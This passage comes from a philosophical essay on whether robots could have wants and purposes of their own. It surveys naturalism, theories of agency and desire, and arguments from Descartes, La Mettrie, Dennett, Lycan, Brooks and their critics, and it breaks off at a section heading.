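# Are humans and robots relevantly alike? Naturalism, agency and the gap between current machines and human minds

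## What the question asks, and the terms it depends on

Philosophers and roboticists disagree about whether humans differ from robots in kind or only in degree. A difference in kind is one that no increase in the robot's complexity or skill would remove. A robot here is an artefact that senses its surroundings and acts on them under its own control, so a robotic vacuum cleaner counts and a remote-controlled car does not. The dispute concerns agency, the capacity to act for ends rather than merely be moved.

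A woman at her desk gets thirsty, walks to the kitchen and fills a glass with water. In the next room, a cleaning robot's battery runs low, and the robot stops sweeping, steers round a chair and docks at its charger. The two episodes match at one level of description: a reserve inside the body falls, something in the body registers the fall, and the body stops its current activity and moves past obstacles to a place where it can refill the reserve. At other levels they do not match at all. The woman is made of living cells, can explain where she is going, and might decide to finish what she is writing first. Any two things are alike in some respects and unlike in others, so we cannot say whether humans and robots are "relevantly alike" until we name the property that matters. Here that property is having wants and purposes of one's own. The woman wants water, but it is much less clear that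 the robot wants electricity, rather than its owner wanting it charged.

### Three claims

Arguments on this subject often start from one claim and end at another. Three of them are worth keeping apart:

- the mechanism claim: human beings are physical mechanisms, that is, physical systems whose behaviour results from the organisation and interaction of their parts;
- the possibility claim: a robot could, in principle, have wants;
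- the present-day claim: some existing robots do have wants.

The mechanism claim does not entail the present-day claim. If humans are mechanisms and humans want things, then some organisation of physical parts is enough for wanting. It does not follow that every organisation is enough, or that a robot vacuum cleaner's is. A heart and a clock are both mechanisms, but only the heart pumps blood. Someone who accepts the mechanism claim still has to look at what the robot's parts do to judge whether it wants anything.

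The step from the mechanism claim to the possibility claim is shorter, but it also needs the further premise that engineers could reproduce the relevant organisation in an artefact. Many philosophers find this plausible because of variable realization, the idea that different physical arrangements can underlie the same mental state. The usual illustration, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), is an intelligent android that thinks about the square root of two although its brain shares no significant physical property with ours. Philosophers use this example to show that a thought cannot be the same thing as one particular brain property, but they assume that such an android could exist. Someone who suspects that wanting requires living tissue can accept the mechanism claim and reject that assumption. Even a convincing demonstration that no current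 robot wants anything would not affect the possibility claim.

### Naturalism and what it implies about wants

Most defenders of the mechanism claim are naturalists. Naturalism is, roughly, the view that everything, including minds, belongs to the natural world that the sciences study. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word has no very precise meaning in current philosophy. It covers both a thesis about what exists (nothing supernatural) and a thesis about method (science has some general authority in finding things out). Few philosophers want to call themselves non-naturalists, so people stretch the word to fit their other views, and knowing that someone is a naturalist tells you rather little about what they think a want is. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Naturalism* list John McDowell, David Chalmers and Jennifer Hornsby among those who understand the word broadly.

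The main argument for the thesis about what exists is causal. Suppose the woman's thirst makes her reach for the tap. Her arm's movement is a physical effect, and as far as anyone can tell, all physical effects have fully physical causes. Unless two independent causes move her arm each time, the thirst cannot be separate from the physical events in her body. The premise about physical causes is empirical, and scientists came to accept it late. Early Newtonians posited special mental and vital forces. The conservation of energy, which physicists accepted in the middle of the nineteenth century, meant that any such forces would have to obey strict laws, and twentieth-century research on nerve cells then found no effects that required them. The argument gives good support to the view that wants have a physical basis, but it does not show which physical things have wants, so it does not settle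 whether the robot has any.

Naturalists take three attitudes to wants. Some reduce them, which means identifying a want with something more basic. If the more basic thing is a specific property of human brains, a robot without such a brain cannot have wants. David Lewis and David Armstrong instead argued that we pick out mental states by their causal roles, and that physical states play those roles, so mental states are those physical states. On their view, a robot could have wants, provided that something in it plays the right causal role.

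Other naturalists think wants are real but not reducible. They hold that every want has some physical basis, which may differ from one creature to the next, and that the want itself can still explain what the creature does. A pigeon that pecks at any red tile pecks at a crimson one because it is red; the exact shade is too specific to be the cause. Similarly, they argue, a person's arm goes up because she wants a taxi, and the exact pattern of firing in her brain is too specific to be the cause. Critics such as Jaegwon Kim object that this gives one movement two causes, the want and its physical basis. Defenders answer that two causes are harmless when one is nothing over and above the other. This second attitude fits most easily with the possibility claim.

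A third group denies that wants exist. They hold that our everyday talk of wanting and believing is a mistaken theory, which science will replace much as it dropped the idea of vital forces. Paul Churchland is the best-known defender of this kind of view. It implies that the woman and the cleaning robot are alike because neither of them wants anything. People who say that humans are "just machines" sometimes mean this, and sometimes mean something very different, that machines could have wants as rich as ours.

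### Agency, wants, purposes and aboutness

The word "agent" has become an industry term. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a May 2026 symposium, Facal (2026) remarks that people increasingly describe machines as agents, such as autonomous agents and conversational agents. Many of these are language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions, uses tools and receives the results. They have no bodies, and calling them agents does not settle whether they act for ends.

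Philosophers use "agent" more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this conception, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. The woman goes to the kitchen because she wants water and believes that there is some there. The standard theory, which builds on Davidson's work, adds that the want and the belief must cause the movement in the right way. Davidson illustrates the wrong way with a climber who intends to loosen his grip to be rid of the man hanging on his rope. The intention unnerves him so much that his hands slip. He has not acted, even though his intention caused the movement he had in mind.

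On this theory, a being made of any material can qualify as an agent if it has the right functional organisation, so whether a robot qualifies depends on whether its internal states are beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. If successful prediction is enough to justify attributing these states, there is no obvious obstacle to attributing them to artificial systems. Realists also require internal states that actually represent the world and the goal, and it is far from obvious that artificial systems have any. Barandiaran and colleagues describe a "minimal agency" that even bacteria have. It requires no representation of a goal, but the organism must regulate its interactions with its surroundings and maintain itself by its own metabolism. Robots don't meet this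 requirement, because docking at a charger restores a robot's energy but the robot does not rebuild its own motor out of what it takes in. So a cleaning robot may count as an intentional agent on one account and as less of an agent than a bacterium on another, even if both accounts agree about how it behaves.

A want is a state that moves its bearer towards some outcome and helps explain why it acts; "desire" means the same thing here. When a person wants something, several things usually happen together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make some, feel an urge for it if she has to wait, find the thought of it pleasant, keep returning to that thought, and judge that tea would be a good idea. The cleaning robot does something like the first of these and, as far as anyone knows, none of the rest. Theories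 of desire disagree about which of them is essential.

The most widely held theory defines wanting in terms of action. In its simplest version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. This is too broad, because it implies that a woman with a stutter wants to stutter. A better version defines wanting as a disposition to take whatever actions one *believes* are likely to bring the thing about. The cleaning robot easily meets the simple definition. Whether it meets the better one depends on whether it has anything that counts as a belief, and this varies by design. A robot that finds its usual route blocked and works out another from a stored map at least has something that might count, while one that only follows a beam to the dock hardly does.

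"Purpose" can mean what something is for, or what an agent is trying to bring about, and the two are easy to confuse. A kettle has a purpose only in the first sense. The robot's docking routine is for keeping the battery charged, but it doesn't follow that the robot is trying to keep it charged.

A related term is intentionality, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* describes as "aboutness". The term does not refer specifically to doing things on purpose. For example, a belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a desire that a mosquito buzz off is directed at the mosquito. Words and pictures also have intentionality when speakers use them to convey what is in their minds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains. A shopping list is about milk because somebody wrote it with milk in mind. Aboutness or purpose is *derived* when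 a thing gets it from a maker or user, and *original* when the thing has it without getting it from either. "Wants and purposes of one's own" must be original in this sense.

### Why consciousness is a separate question

Philosophers disagree about whether a robot would have to feel something in order to want anything. Galen Strawson holds that desire requires consciousness, and he ties it to dispositions to feel pleasure and displeasure. But the action-based theory does not mention feeling, and Timothy Schroeder's theory, which identifies desire with a form of unconscious learning from reward, implies that a creature unable to feel or even to move could have desires. Schroeder's view strikes most people as odd at first, but it is a serious attempt to describe what the brain is doing.

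Ordinary action also gives some reason to doubt that agency depends on consciousness. People change gear and improvise jazz without consciously deliberating, and defenders of the standard theory of agency do not require them to. "Want" may also cover two different states. In *Pleasure and Desire*, a piece on his 2025 book about how we explain actions, Carruthers distinguishes desires that involve feeling from goal states and complains that many philosophers conflate them. If he is right, a machine might have goal states without felt desires, and anyone who asked whether it "wants" anything would need to say which they meant. These points do not show that consciousness is irrelevant to agency, but they do mean that anyone who claims agency depends on consciousness needs to argue for it.

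### Descartes's animals and La Mettrie's humans

The comparison between humans and machines is much older than robots. In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes asked his readers to regard the body as a machine made by God, incomparably better arranged than the automata people build but subject to the same rules of mechanics. He thought the heart's motion followed from the layout of its parts, as a clock's does from its weights and wheels. He extended this mechanical account to some behaviour, holding that hunger and thirst, acting through the brain and nerves, could move the limbs in ways suited to the body's needs without guidance from the will.

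Descartes held that animals are machines of this sort and nothing more. If someone built a machine with the organs and outward form of an ape, he argued, we could not tell that it differed in nature from a real ape. But two tests would distinguish a machine in human shape from a person. The first was language. A builder might make the machine cry out when touched, but it could never arrange words to answer aptly whatever people said to it. The second was flexible action. Reason is "an universal instrument", useful on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action, so it would fail at some tasks however well it did others. He did not count outstanding skill at one task as evidence of reason, since a clock measures time better than we do. He thought animals failed both tests. Parrots utter words without showing that they understand them, while people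 born deaf invent signs to make their thoughts known.

Descartes concluded that humans have a rational soul, which matter could never produce and which God must create expressly. His two tests don't adequately support that conclusion. The second rests on a guess that a machine needs a separate part for every action, but a computer can run many programs on the same hardware. As for the language test, conversational programs now reply aptly to most of what people type. More important for this report, both tests measure understanding rather than wanting, so a machine could pass them without wanting anything, while a dog that wants water would fail.

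The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie rejected the soul but kept the idea of the body as a machine. He published *L'Homme machine* anonymously in Leiden in late 1747, though it was dated 1748, according to the note on the text in the Cambridge edition of La Mettrie's *Machine Man*. Much of the book lists ways in which the state of the body governs the state of the mind. In *Man a Machine*, La Mettrie reports that opium changes even the will, putting people to sleep when they wanted to stay awake, and he describes a Swiss bailiff who was a lenient judge when fasting but a hanging judge after a large dinner. In response to the language test, he proposed giving a clever-looking ape, neither too young nor too old, to Amman, a celebrated teacher of the deaf. He had very little doubt that it could learn to speak. He wrote that man was to the ape as Huygens's planetary clock was to an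 ordinary watch, with more wheels and more springs. He also thought that Vaucanson, who made a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck, would have needed only more skill to make a talking man.

The medical cases leave the soul with less to explain, but they don't prove as much as La Mettrie wanted. Descartes had said that the soul must be joined to the body more closely than a pilot to a ship in order to have appetites like ours, and a soul joined in that way might well feel the effects of the opium. La Mettrie admitted that he connected thought with matter without being able to see the links, and he treated the talking machine as something still to be built. Caldwell's *Dan Dennett and the Conscious Robot* traces a line from Descartes's animals through La Mettrie to Dennett, for whom human beings are a race of conscious robots.

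## The argument that a human being is a kind of robot

Dennett (1994), in *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, turned La Mettrie's comparison into an argument. The best reason for thinking that robots might one day be conscious, he wrote, is that human beings are conscious and "we are a sort of robot ourselves". He meant that we are very complex physical mechanisms that control and sustain themselves, that natural selection designed us, and that we work on the same principles as everything else in living things, such as digestion and self-repair. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

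1. Human beings are physical mechanisms.
2. Human beings are conscious.
3. So some physical mechanisms are conscious.
4. Nothing that distinguishes a manufactured robot from a human being (its material, its origin, its simplicity) makes consciousness impossible for it.
5. So a manufactured robot could be conscious.

The argument requires only that humans are physical mechanisms, not that somebody manufactured us, as the word "robot" usually implies. Replacing "a sort of robot" with "a physical mechanism" would remove the shock value without otherwise changing the argument.

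In his 2003 book *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett claimed that each of us is made of mindless robots and nothing else. These robots are very small. *On the Robots Inside Us*, also by Dennett, lists haemoglobin molecules, antibodies and neurons among the machinery that makes up a body. The words "nothing else" in the 2003 claim exclude any non-mechanical ingredient, so the claim restates step 1 vividly but is not evidence for it. It also leaves open what the whole person is like. If Dennett is right, mindless parts can make up a whole with a mind, so a whole can differ from its parts. A choir is made of singers but is not itself a singer, and a person made of tiny robots likewise need not be a robot.

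The 1994 paper is about consciousness, so the argument has to change a little to apply to agency. We can replace "are conscious" with "have wants" throughout. Step 1 stays the same, and step 2 becomes the claim that people want things, which almost everyone accepts, although eliminativists such as Paul Churchland do not. Step 3 still follows, but step 4 needs a new defence, because a difference that is irrelevant to feeling might matter for wanting.

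### Four objections to conscious robots

Dennett defends step 4 by answering four objections. One is that robots are purely material, while consciousness requires something immaterial. His reply is mostly historical. Thales thought the lodestone had a soul, but physicists now understand magnetism very well, and biologists have explained reproduction in molecular terms. Dennett asks why the brain should be the only complex physical object in contact with another realm. He adds that nobody has made sense of how the two realms would interact, and he suspects that people believe in immaterial minds because they want to protect the mind from science.

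That suspicion has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The historical record is some evidence, but a dualist will say that magnetism was never a good guide to minds. The physiological evidence that physical effects have physical causes gives Dennett better support. In a comment on Lycan's *Qualitative Experience in Machines*, Frank Jackson points out another weakness in the objection, which Dennett does not mention. Dualists think that laws of nature connect bodily facts with experiences. If those laws connect experiences with the way a body is organised, whatever it is made of, then a robot with the right organisation would have experiences too. So dualism alone doesn't exclude conscious robots. Descartes could exclude them only because he thought that God creates each soul expressly.

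A materialist might object instead that robots are inorganic and that only an organic brain can be conscious. Dennett replies that biochemists have traced the powers of organic compounds to mechanisms, and he infers that other materials could reproduce those mechanisms at some scale. He allows that brain chemistry might be too fast and compact for anything else to match, in which case engineers should use organic parts. He would not count it as cheating if a team gave its robot polymer muscles because electric motors were too noisy for its artificial ears.

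Being able to explain a process does not show that it can be reproduced in a different material. Chemists can explain why water dissolves salt and, for the same reasons, why candle wax does not. To know whether silicon could do what neurons do, we would have to know which properties of neurons matter. Gabriel argues in *Could a Robot be Conscious?* that the word "consciousness" may refer to a process with biological prerequisites that nobody has yet identified, just as people referred to H2O as "water" long before anyone knew about molecules. He accepts that different tissues underlie consciousness in different species, but he denies that this is evidence that inanimate matter would also support it.

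He is right about that, but he then concludes that no robot built entirely from inanimate matter could be conscious, and the evidence doesn't support this. All the conscious beings we know of are animals, but we would expect the same if silicon could support consciousness and nobody had yet built the right machine. Even if organic parts were necessary, a robot with laboratory-grown tissue in its control system would still be an artefact. The objection would then limit the materials engineers could use without showing that they couldn't make something with a mind.

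The next objection is that robots are manufactured, and that only something born could be conscious. Dennett compares this with the idea that a perfect imitation of a wine must be worse than the original. There are good legal reasons to care where a bottle came from, but a perfect imitation tastes the same. An atom-for-atom copy of you might have no claim to your belongings, but he thinks it preposterous to deny that the copy would be a feeling, conscious person. He takes a practical version of the objection more seriously. Building an adult robot mind by hand might be so much work that engineers would have to start with an infant robot and let it learn. He compares building the adult mind by hand to making *Schindler's List* by computer animation rather than filming actors, which is much easier.

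The example of the copied person is persuasive for consciousness. If the copy stubbed its toe a minute after being assembled, we would expect the toe to hurt. The example is less decisive for agency, because purposes may depend on history in a way that pain does not seem to. A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from the real note only in its origin, but it still isn't money. Someone might similarly argue that a robot's purposes are only borrowed from its makers. A commenter on the forum pressed Lycan on this point, since he had once explained mental functions in terms of evolutionary history. Lycan answered that a mental state needs the right function, but that functions can come from deliberate selection by designers just as well as from natural selection. The example of the copied person does not support this substantive claim about where purposes come from.

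The remaining objection is that robots will always be too simple. A human being has trillions of molecular parts and thousands of kinds of cells, including many species of microbe that live inside us. If consciousness needed all of that, Dennett says, a single conscious robot would use up the planet's engineering resources for millennia. He considers this the most defensible reason for predicting that nobody will ever build one. But as an objection to step 4 it concedes the main point, because the only obstacle it raises is a lack of resources. It is weaker still as an objection about wants. A dog that scratches at the door wants to go out, and nobody thinks a creature must be as complex as a human being to want something.

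### Replacing the parts one by one

Dennett also doubts that all the complexity is necessary. Artificial heart valves work well, although they are far simpler than the ones they replace. Artificial eyes and ears need not be as good as natural ones to count as eyes and ears. If an eye can be artificial, he asks, why not an optic nerve, and so on "all the way in"? He sees no reason to think any one part of the brain is irreplaceable, if we accept some loss of function. An artificial brain would then be possible in principle, like an artificial heart, but much harder to make and connect.

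The heart valve is a helpful example because surgeons know what a valve is for. It has to let blood through in one direction, and an engineer can ignore everything else about it. Nobody can say so precisely what most parts of the brain have to do. The argument also allows each replacement to lose some function, and these losses could add up. A person may be much the same after one crude replacement, but it doesn't follow that she would be after ten thousand. Dennett would count even a crude, second-rate artificial consciousness as a success. That is reasonable if the replacements leave a crude consciousness, but they might not leave any consciousness.

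Lycan describes a cleaner case. A virus is gradually destroying the nervous system of a woman called Henrietta, and surgeons replace her neurons a few at a time with tiny electronic devices that do the same work. Her intelligence, personality, perception and reports of what she feels all stay the same. Eventually no natural neurons remain. Anyone who denies that machines can have experiences must say that hers stopped at some point, but it would be hard to say which operation ended them, especially since Henrietta would deny that any had.

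The difficulty of drawing a line does not show that there is no difference between the two ends of the series. A man can lose his hair one strand at a time and still end up bald. Lycan uses the case only to put the burden of proof on his opponents, and in his replies he agrees that it does not settle anything. William Robinson explains why in his comment. Henrietta keeps whatever caused her experiences if the devices enter the same states of activity as the neurons did, but she may have lost it if they only produce the same behaviour in a different way. Her protests would be the same in either case. Stuart Hameroff, who developed a quantum theory of consciousness with Roger Penrose, objects that the surgery would fail, because consciousness depends on neurons that electrical junctions have fused into synchronised groups. His theory is highly speculative, but he is right that the phrase "does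 the same work" contains an unstated empirical assumption.

How much the case proves about agency depends on what wanting is. Suppose that before the operations, Henrietta wanted to visit Lisbon. Afterwards she still looks up flights, saves money, and changes her plans when she learns that the airport is closed. On the action-based theory of desire, she still wants to go, because the surgery preserved her dispositions to act. If that theory is correct, the sceptic can't appeal to some further fact about whether she wants to go, as there may be about whether she has experiences. The replacement argument is then stronger for wants than for consciousness.

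The argument still has a gap, because Dennett and Lycan test the differences between people and robots mostly one at a time. The copied person is manufactured, but she is made of flesh. Henrietta has electronic neurons, but she was born, grew up and acquired her wants in the ordinary way. A critic could accept Dennett and Lycan's conclusions about both cases and say that either a living body or a natural history is enough for having purposes of one's own, but that a robot has no such purposes because it has neither.

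### Lycan's parity claim

Besides discussing individual cases, Lycan makes a general claim, which he calls the "goose-gander thesis", that any objection to experience in machines is equally a problem for experience in human beings. The same test applies to wants. Suppose someone says that a robot can't really want anything because it only does what its circuits make it do. A materialist thinks that a thirsty woman only does what her neurons make her do, so if the objection is good, she doesn't want water either. Pointing out that none of the robot's components wants anything doesn't help, because none of her neurons wants anything either.

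Lycan imagines Harry, a lifelike android who can do anything a talented adult can do and who processes information much as we do. We attribute mental states to other people because of how they behave. Harry behaves in the same ways, so we have the same evidence about him, and the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to set that evidence aside to find a relevant difference. Lycan remarks that some philosophers will readily grant Harry beliefs but find desires a bit harder to grant.

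Robinson and Cara Spencer reply that, besides observing other people's behaviour, we know that they are built like us. Lycan concedes that material similarity would add to the case, but he still thinks that behaviour would be enough for us to attribute minds to visitors from another planet. Another commentator asks why Lycan may assume that someone could build Harry, when his opponents may not assume that minds need living matter. Lycan answers that his opponents say no machine could have experiences, however similar to us it was, and that a single coherent imaginary case is enough to refute a claim of conceptual impossibility. This is a fair defence, but there might still be a physical reason why nobody could build Harry, and Lycan leaves that question to science.

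### Brooks's version, and Talbott's complaint

Brooks (2002), a roboticist who then directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, argues for much the same conclusion in *Flesh and Machines*. He counts our bodies as machines because they consist of molecules that interact according to definite rules, and he writes, "We are machines, as are our spouses, our children, and our dogs." He argues that a machine can have emotions, since people have them. An exact copy of a person built by engineers would therefore have emotions too, and so would a slightly altered copy, since people already differ from one another. Brooks thinks that with enough further changes, engineers might arrive at something made of silicon and steel that functions as a human being does.

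The "perhaps" is needed because all people are made of flesh and blood, so the differences between them tell us little about changes that go beyond flesh and blood. Brooks also claims, though his argument does not need it, that human beings differ from his walking robot Genghis in quantity but not in quality. He thinks that simple rules produce us, just as they produce the robot's walk. But things made of the same elements can still differ in quality, as a sonnet and a shopping list do even though both consist of letters.

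Brooks says that he holds two inconsistent sets of beliefs. He believes that his children are machines, and he also loves them unconditionally. He concludes that we "overanthropomorphize" human beings, who are mere machines after all. That conclusion undermines his argument, which needs people's emotions to be real. If we exaggerate when we say that people have emotions, people are not an example of a machine that has them. If we don't exaggerate, some machines have emotions, and loving one is consistent with believing that it is a machine.

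Talbott (2003), in a review essay also called *Flesh and Machines*, complains that Brooks repeats his main premise without defending it. When Brooks says that molecular interactions are all there is, Talbott asks what these interactions are. Physicists no longer describe the lowest level as anything like a machine, and they don't know whether they have reached the lowest level. If Brooks prefers to start from a higher level, such as molecules, Talbott asks why he should not start from the whole organism instead.

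The complaint about assertion is fair, but other writers supply more of the missing argument. Carroll (2015), in *We Are All Machines That Think*, says that physicists have a complete list of the particles and forces that make up the matter we see around us, with no room for extra forces in living things. If he is right, it doesn't matter here how far down physics goes, because no deeper discovery would distinguish a person from a laptop. Talbott's point about quantum physics also proves too much, because transistors depend on quantum effects as well. If those effects meant that people were not machines, computers would not be machines either.

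Talbott has a better point about organisation. Drawing on the cell biologist and philosopher Lenny Moss, he says that each part of a cell, including the DNA, is both a cause and an effect of the others, so the cell's order does not come from a one-way chain of causes. This is a good reason to doubt that people are much like Genghis, but they could still be mechanisms, since the parts of a mechanism can affect one another in both directions.

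### The objection that robots are not alive

Gabriel says that a robot is more like a beach than a dog or a bee, because neither a robot nor a beach is alive. Lycan asks what being alive consists in. If it means moving by oneself, regulating one's own growth or reproducing, then a machine could do it. If it means having a metabolism or being made of protein, he grants that machines are probably not alive, but he can't see what either has to do with experience. He adds that if Henrietta stopped being alive when she lost her last neuron, her friends should hold a funeral for her even though she could still talk to them.

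Metabolism looks more relevant when the question is whether a robot can want anything. Douglas Long, the most persistent commentator on this point, argues that living things have needs that come from their own nature. Food and water attract them and injury threatens them, and this background lets us explain their behaviour by their desires. A machine may search Mars for rocks that interest geologists without having any interest in the rocks itself. Long thinks engineers could make Harry behave exactly like someone in pain without giving him any concerns for the behaviour to express. Lycan can't easily answer this with his parity claim, because on Long's view people have the feature that robots lack. Lycan says he is unconvinced, but admits that he has no compelling argument against Long either and calls it a stalemate.

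I think Long is right that something has to be at stake for an agent, but he moves too easily from needs to wants. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C, but none of them wanted it under that description, because nobody had heard of it. A tomato plant needs water but probably doesn't want anything. A collector can also badly want a stamp that meets no biological need. Perhaps a creature must maintain itself to have any wants at all, but that theory of agency needs an argument, because it doesn't follow just from the fact that organisms have needs.

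Dennett's own answer concerns Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks's group at MIT was then building. The group planned to give Cog preferences and make it partly responsible for its own welfare. Dennett argued that things would then matter to Cog, for reasons exactly parallel to those we give for animals. He didn't mind if critics spoke of "goal-registrations" instead of wants, and he accepted that Cog's pleasures and pains might be crude, like a clam's or a housefly's. He concluded that sceptics now bore most of the burden of proof. That seems too strong. Built-in preferences make it reasonable to ask whether a robot wants things, but Long could accept that Cog had such preferences and still say that it was pursuing its designers' ends.

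### Running the argument backwards

Someone who accepts the parity claim does not have to conclude that machines could have minds. If an objection counts equally against robots and against people as materialists describe them, one can keep the objection and give up materialism. The crudest version of this reversed argument is that if naturalism is true, then we are robots, but we plainly are not robots, so naturalism is false. This argument uses "robot" in two senses. We plainly are not manufactured and do not move like toys, but naturalism implies only that we are physical mechanisms, and it is not plain that we aren't.

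The philosopher Angus Menuge's version is much better and is about agency from the start. According to what he calls scientific materialism, everything happens through the undirected behaviour of matter, by law, chance or both. But agents have goals and act for reasons. A materialist can deny that there are agents, as Churchland does, but then scientists do not really design experiments or draw conclusions, and it is hard to see what would make science rational. So most materialists try to explain agency, usually by saying that a mental state is whatever plays a certain functional role.

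Menuge thinks this leads to a dilemma about the word "function". If a function is just a mapping from inputs to outputs, it leaves out what the state is about and what reasons the agent has. A computer could match questions about baseball to the right answers in a database without any idea what baseball is. If a function is instead a contribution to a system's goals, the explanation puts goals into nature, which materialism was supposed to exclude. He also doesn't think Dennett can get goals from natural selection, because selection has no aims and only preserves what worked in the past.

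Raymond Tallis reaches a similar conclusion in *Freedom: An Impossible Reality* (2021), as Clark (2022), in *Jail Break*, reports in a critical article. Tallis starts from intentionality. We can think about possibilities that are not actual and choose among them, and he holds that nothing in neural activity could account for this. Even science is unnatural in his view, because people must stand apart from nature in order to describe it. Combining his argument with Menuge's gives a stronger one than the crude version:

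1. To act for an end, an agent must be in a state that is about an outcome which has not happened and may never happen.
2. Physical states only have causal relations to other things that actually exist or happen.
3. So no arrangement of physical states is enough for acting for an end.
4. People act for ends.
5. So people are not just physical mechanisms.

Clark, a naturalist, replies that we can't know in advance that science will never explain intentionality, so a present gap in our understanding does not show that intentionality lies outside nature. He also distinguishes two levels of explanation. We may be unable to translate "she voted for it because she thought it was fair" into a description of neurons, but it doesn't follow that her reasons are independent of her neurons. If she had thought something different, her brain would have been in a different state. Finally, he argues that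 independence from physical causes would make us worse agents. We want our decisions to depend reliably on our evidence and priorities, and a break in the causal chain would only put something arbitrary between our reasons and our actions.

Naturalists can also use the point about levels to answer Menuge's dilemma. They can say that matter has no goals at the level of molecules but that some large arrangements of it do, just as no molecule is alive but some arrangements of molecules are. Menuge counts this as abandoning materialism, but it abandons only his definition of materialism. He concludes in favour of Intelligent Design, the view that some features of nature are best explained by an intelligent cause. That conclusion needs a further argument, because even if human agency were irreducible, this would not be evidence about whether anybody designed the cell.

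Still, Clark's replies are mainly defensive. They show that intentionality might be natural, but they don't explain how a brain state can be about something that doesn't exist. He admits that we may never have a full explanation. His argument about reliable decisions is a good answer to Tallis's view of free will, but it doesn't address the second premise in the list, that physical states can only be related to what is actual. To refute that premise, a naturalist would need a worked-out theory of how a physical state comes to have a goal.

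Those who run the argument in either direction agree that people have purposes of their own, and that if naturalism is true, people are physical mechanisms. They disagree about the premise that no physical mechanism could have purposes of its own. Dennett, Lycan and Brooks accept that people are mechanisms and reject this premise. Menuge and Tallis accept the premise, or something close to it, and reject the idea that people are only mechanisms. Churchland instead denies that anyone has purposes in the ordinary sense.

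I think the claim that people are mechanisms is better supported than the claim that mechanisms can't have purposes. There is a great deal of physiological evidence for the first, and it doesn't depend on anybody's opinion of robots. The second rests mostly on the difficulty of seeing how physical states could be about anything. I therefore find the forward direction of the argument more convincing, but the difficulty is real, and calling ourselves robots doesn't remove it.

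### What follows if the argument succeeds

Gabriel calls a possibility "extremely weak" if it involves no contradiction but nothing we know supports it, and he puts conscious robots in this category. If Dennett's argument works for agency, the possibility of robots with wants is stronger than that, because we would know that one kind of physical mechanism, ourselves, has wants, and we would know of no feature of robots that prevents them from having wants too. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, although it doesn't tell us which robots would have wants or how to build one.

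The argument that a human being is a kind of robot gives no reason to think that any existing robot wants anything, and it would be just as good if nobody had ever built one. Its defenders mostly accept this. The published Royal Society version of Dennett's *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot* (1994) opens with the prediction that nobody is likely to make a robot that is conscious in just the way we are. Lycan explicitly sets aside the machines of the 1990s, which he says had nothing like a human range of behaviour. Brooks helped to develop My Real Baby, a doll whose software included a model of emotions and which cried for its bottle when its hunger level rose. Although an engineer once hurried round the office to find it a bottle, Brooks reports that everyone who worked on the doll, himself included, regarded its emotions as fake.

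## Thought experiments on whether a robot's purposes are its own

When a cleaning robot docks at its charger, most people would say the purpose belongs to the owner, who wants clean floors, or to the engineers who wrote the docking routine. The philosopher John Searle holds a general version of this view in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He argues that we say an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools extend our purposes, so we naturally describe them in words that are literally true only of us. If he is right, the robot's purposes are derived from people's purposes, just as a shopping list gets its meaning from the person who wrote it.

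Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, show how the intuition that a machine's goals are borrowed from us persists as machines get cleverer. An encyclopedia contains information only because people made it for their own use. If we put its text into a computer that answers typed questions, naive users might think they were talking to somebody, but the system would still be a tool whose only goal is one we gave it. A chess computer has a slightly more independent goal, beating its opponent, and some of its internal states represent positions on the board, but it still seems to be our toy. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought persuasive but "not really an argument", and they are right, because nothing in it shows which feature of these machines makes their goals borrowed.

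These examples are mostly about meaning, but they also bear on purpose because a want has to be about something. If a robot's internal states are about things only because its users treat them as signals, then its wants also get their content from those users.

### The vending machine that moved to Panama

Dennett's simplest example is the coin tester in an American soft-drink machine. A quarter puts the tester into a physical state, which he calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. We might say that Q means "this is a US quarter". But the tester sometimes rejects good quarters, and a metal slug of the right kind can also put it into state Q.

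Dennett says that accepting the slug counts as a mistake only because the tester's designers, owners and users intend it to detect quarters. The laws of physics don't make it a mistake, since a slug puts the tester into Q just as reliably as a quarter does. Someone who looked only at the mechanism could call it a quarter-or-slug detector, and then accepting the slug would be correct.

Now suppose someone ships the tester to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't distinguish those made from 1966 to 1984 from quarters, although people easily can. The unaltered tester goes into the same physical state as before, but that state now has a different meaning, because a quarter-balboa is the right coin and a US quarter is a slug.

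The first balboa the tester accepts is harder to interpret. Ruth Millikan ties a thing's function to what it was selected for, and Dennett agrees with her that the answer depends on how the tester got to Panama. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi franchise chose it because it could recognise balboas, its first acceptance is correct. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though it becomes a balboa detector once someone sees that it is useful and starts using it as one. Dennett also imagines that a counter inside it still shows 1,435,792 coins from its years in America, and asks whether this would count in favour of its old function. It is hard to see why it should, since a tally of past coins doesn't determine which coins the tester ought to accept now.

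Philosophers on both sides can accept all this about a coin tester, but they disagree over Dennett's claim that the same is true of people. Suppose someone takes a man called Jones to a planet that has "schmorses", animals that only a trained biologist could tell from horses. When Jones sees one, does he mistakenly believe it is a horse, or correctly believe it is a schmorse? Dennett's opponents, including Searle, Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, think there is a fact about what Jones believes, however hard it is to discover. Dennett thinks we should interpret Jones by the same practical rules we use for the coin tester.

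The coin tester is a poor model of an agent, though. It only sorts coins, and sorting them correctly makes no difference to it. Perhaps the meanings of its states are only borrowed because the tester itself has no use for those states. Dennett's other story is about a machine that has a use for its own states.

### The robot that guards a sleeper

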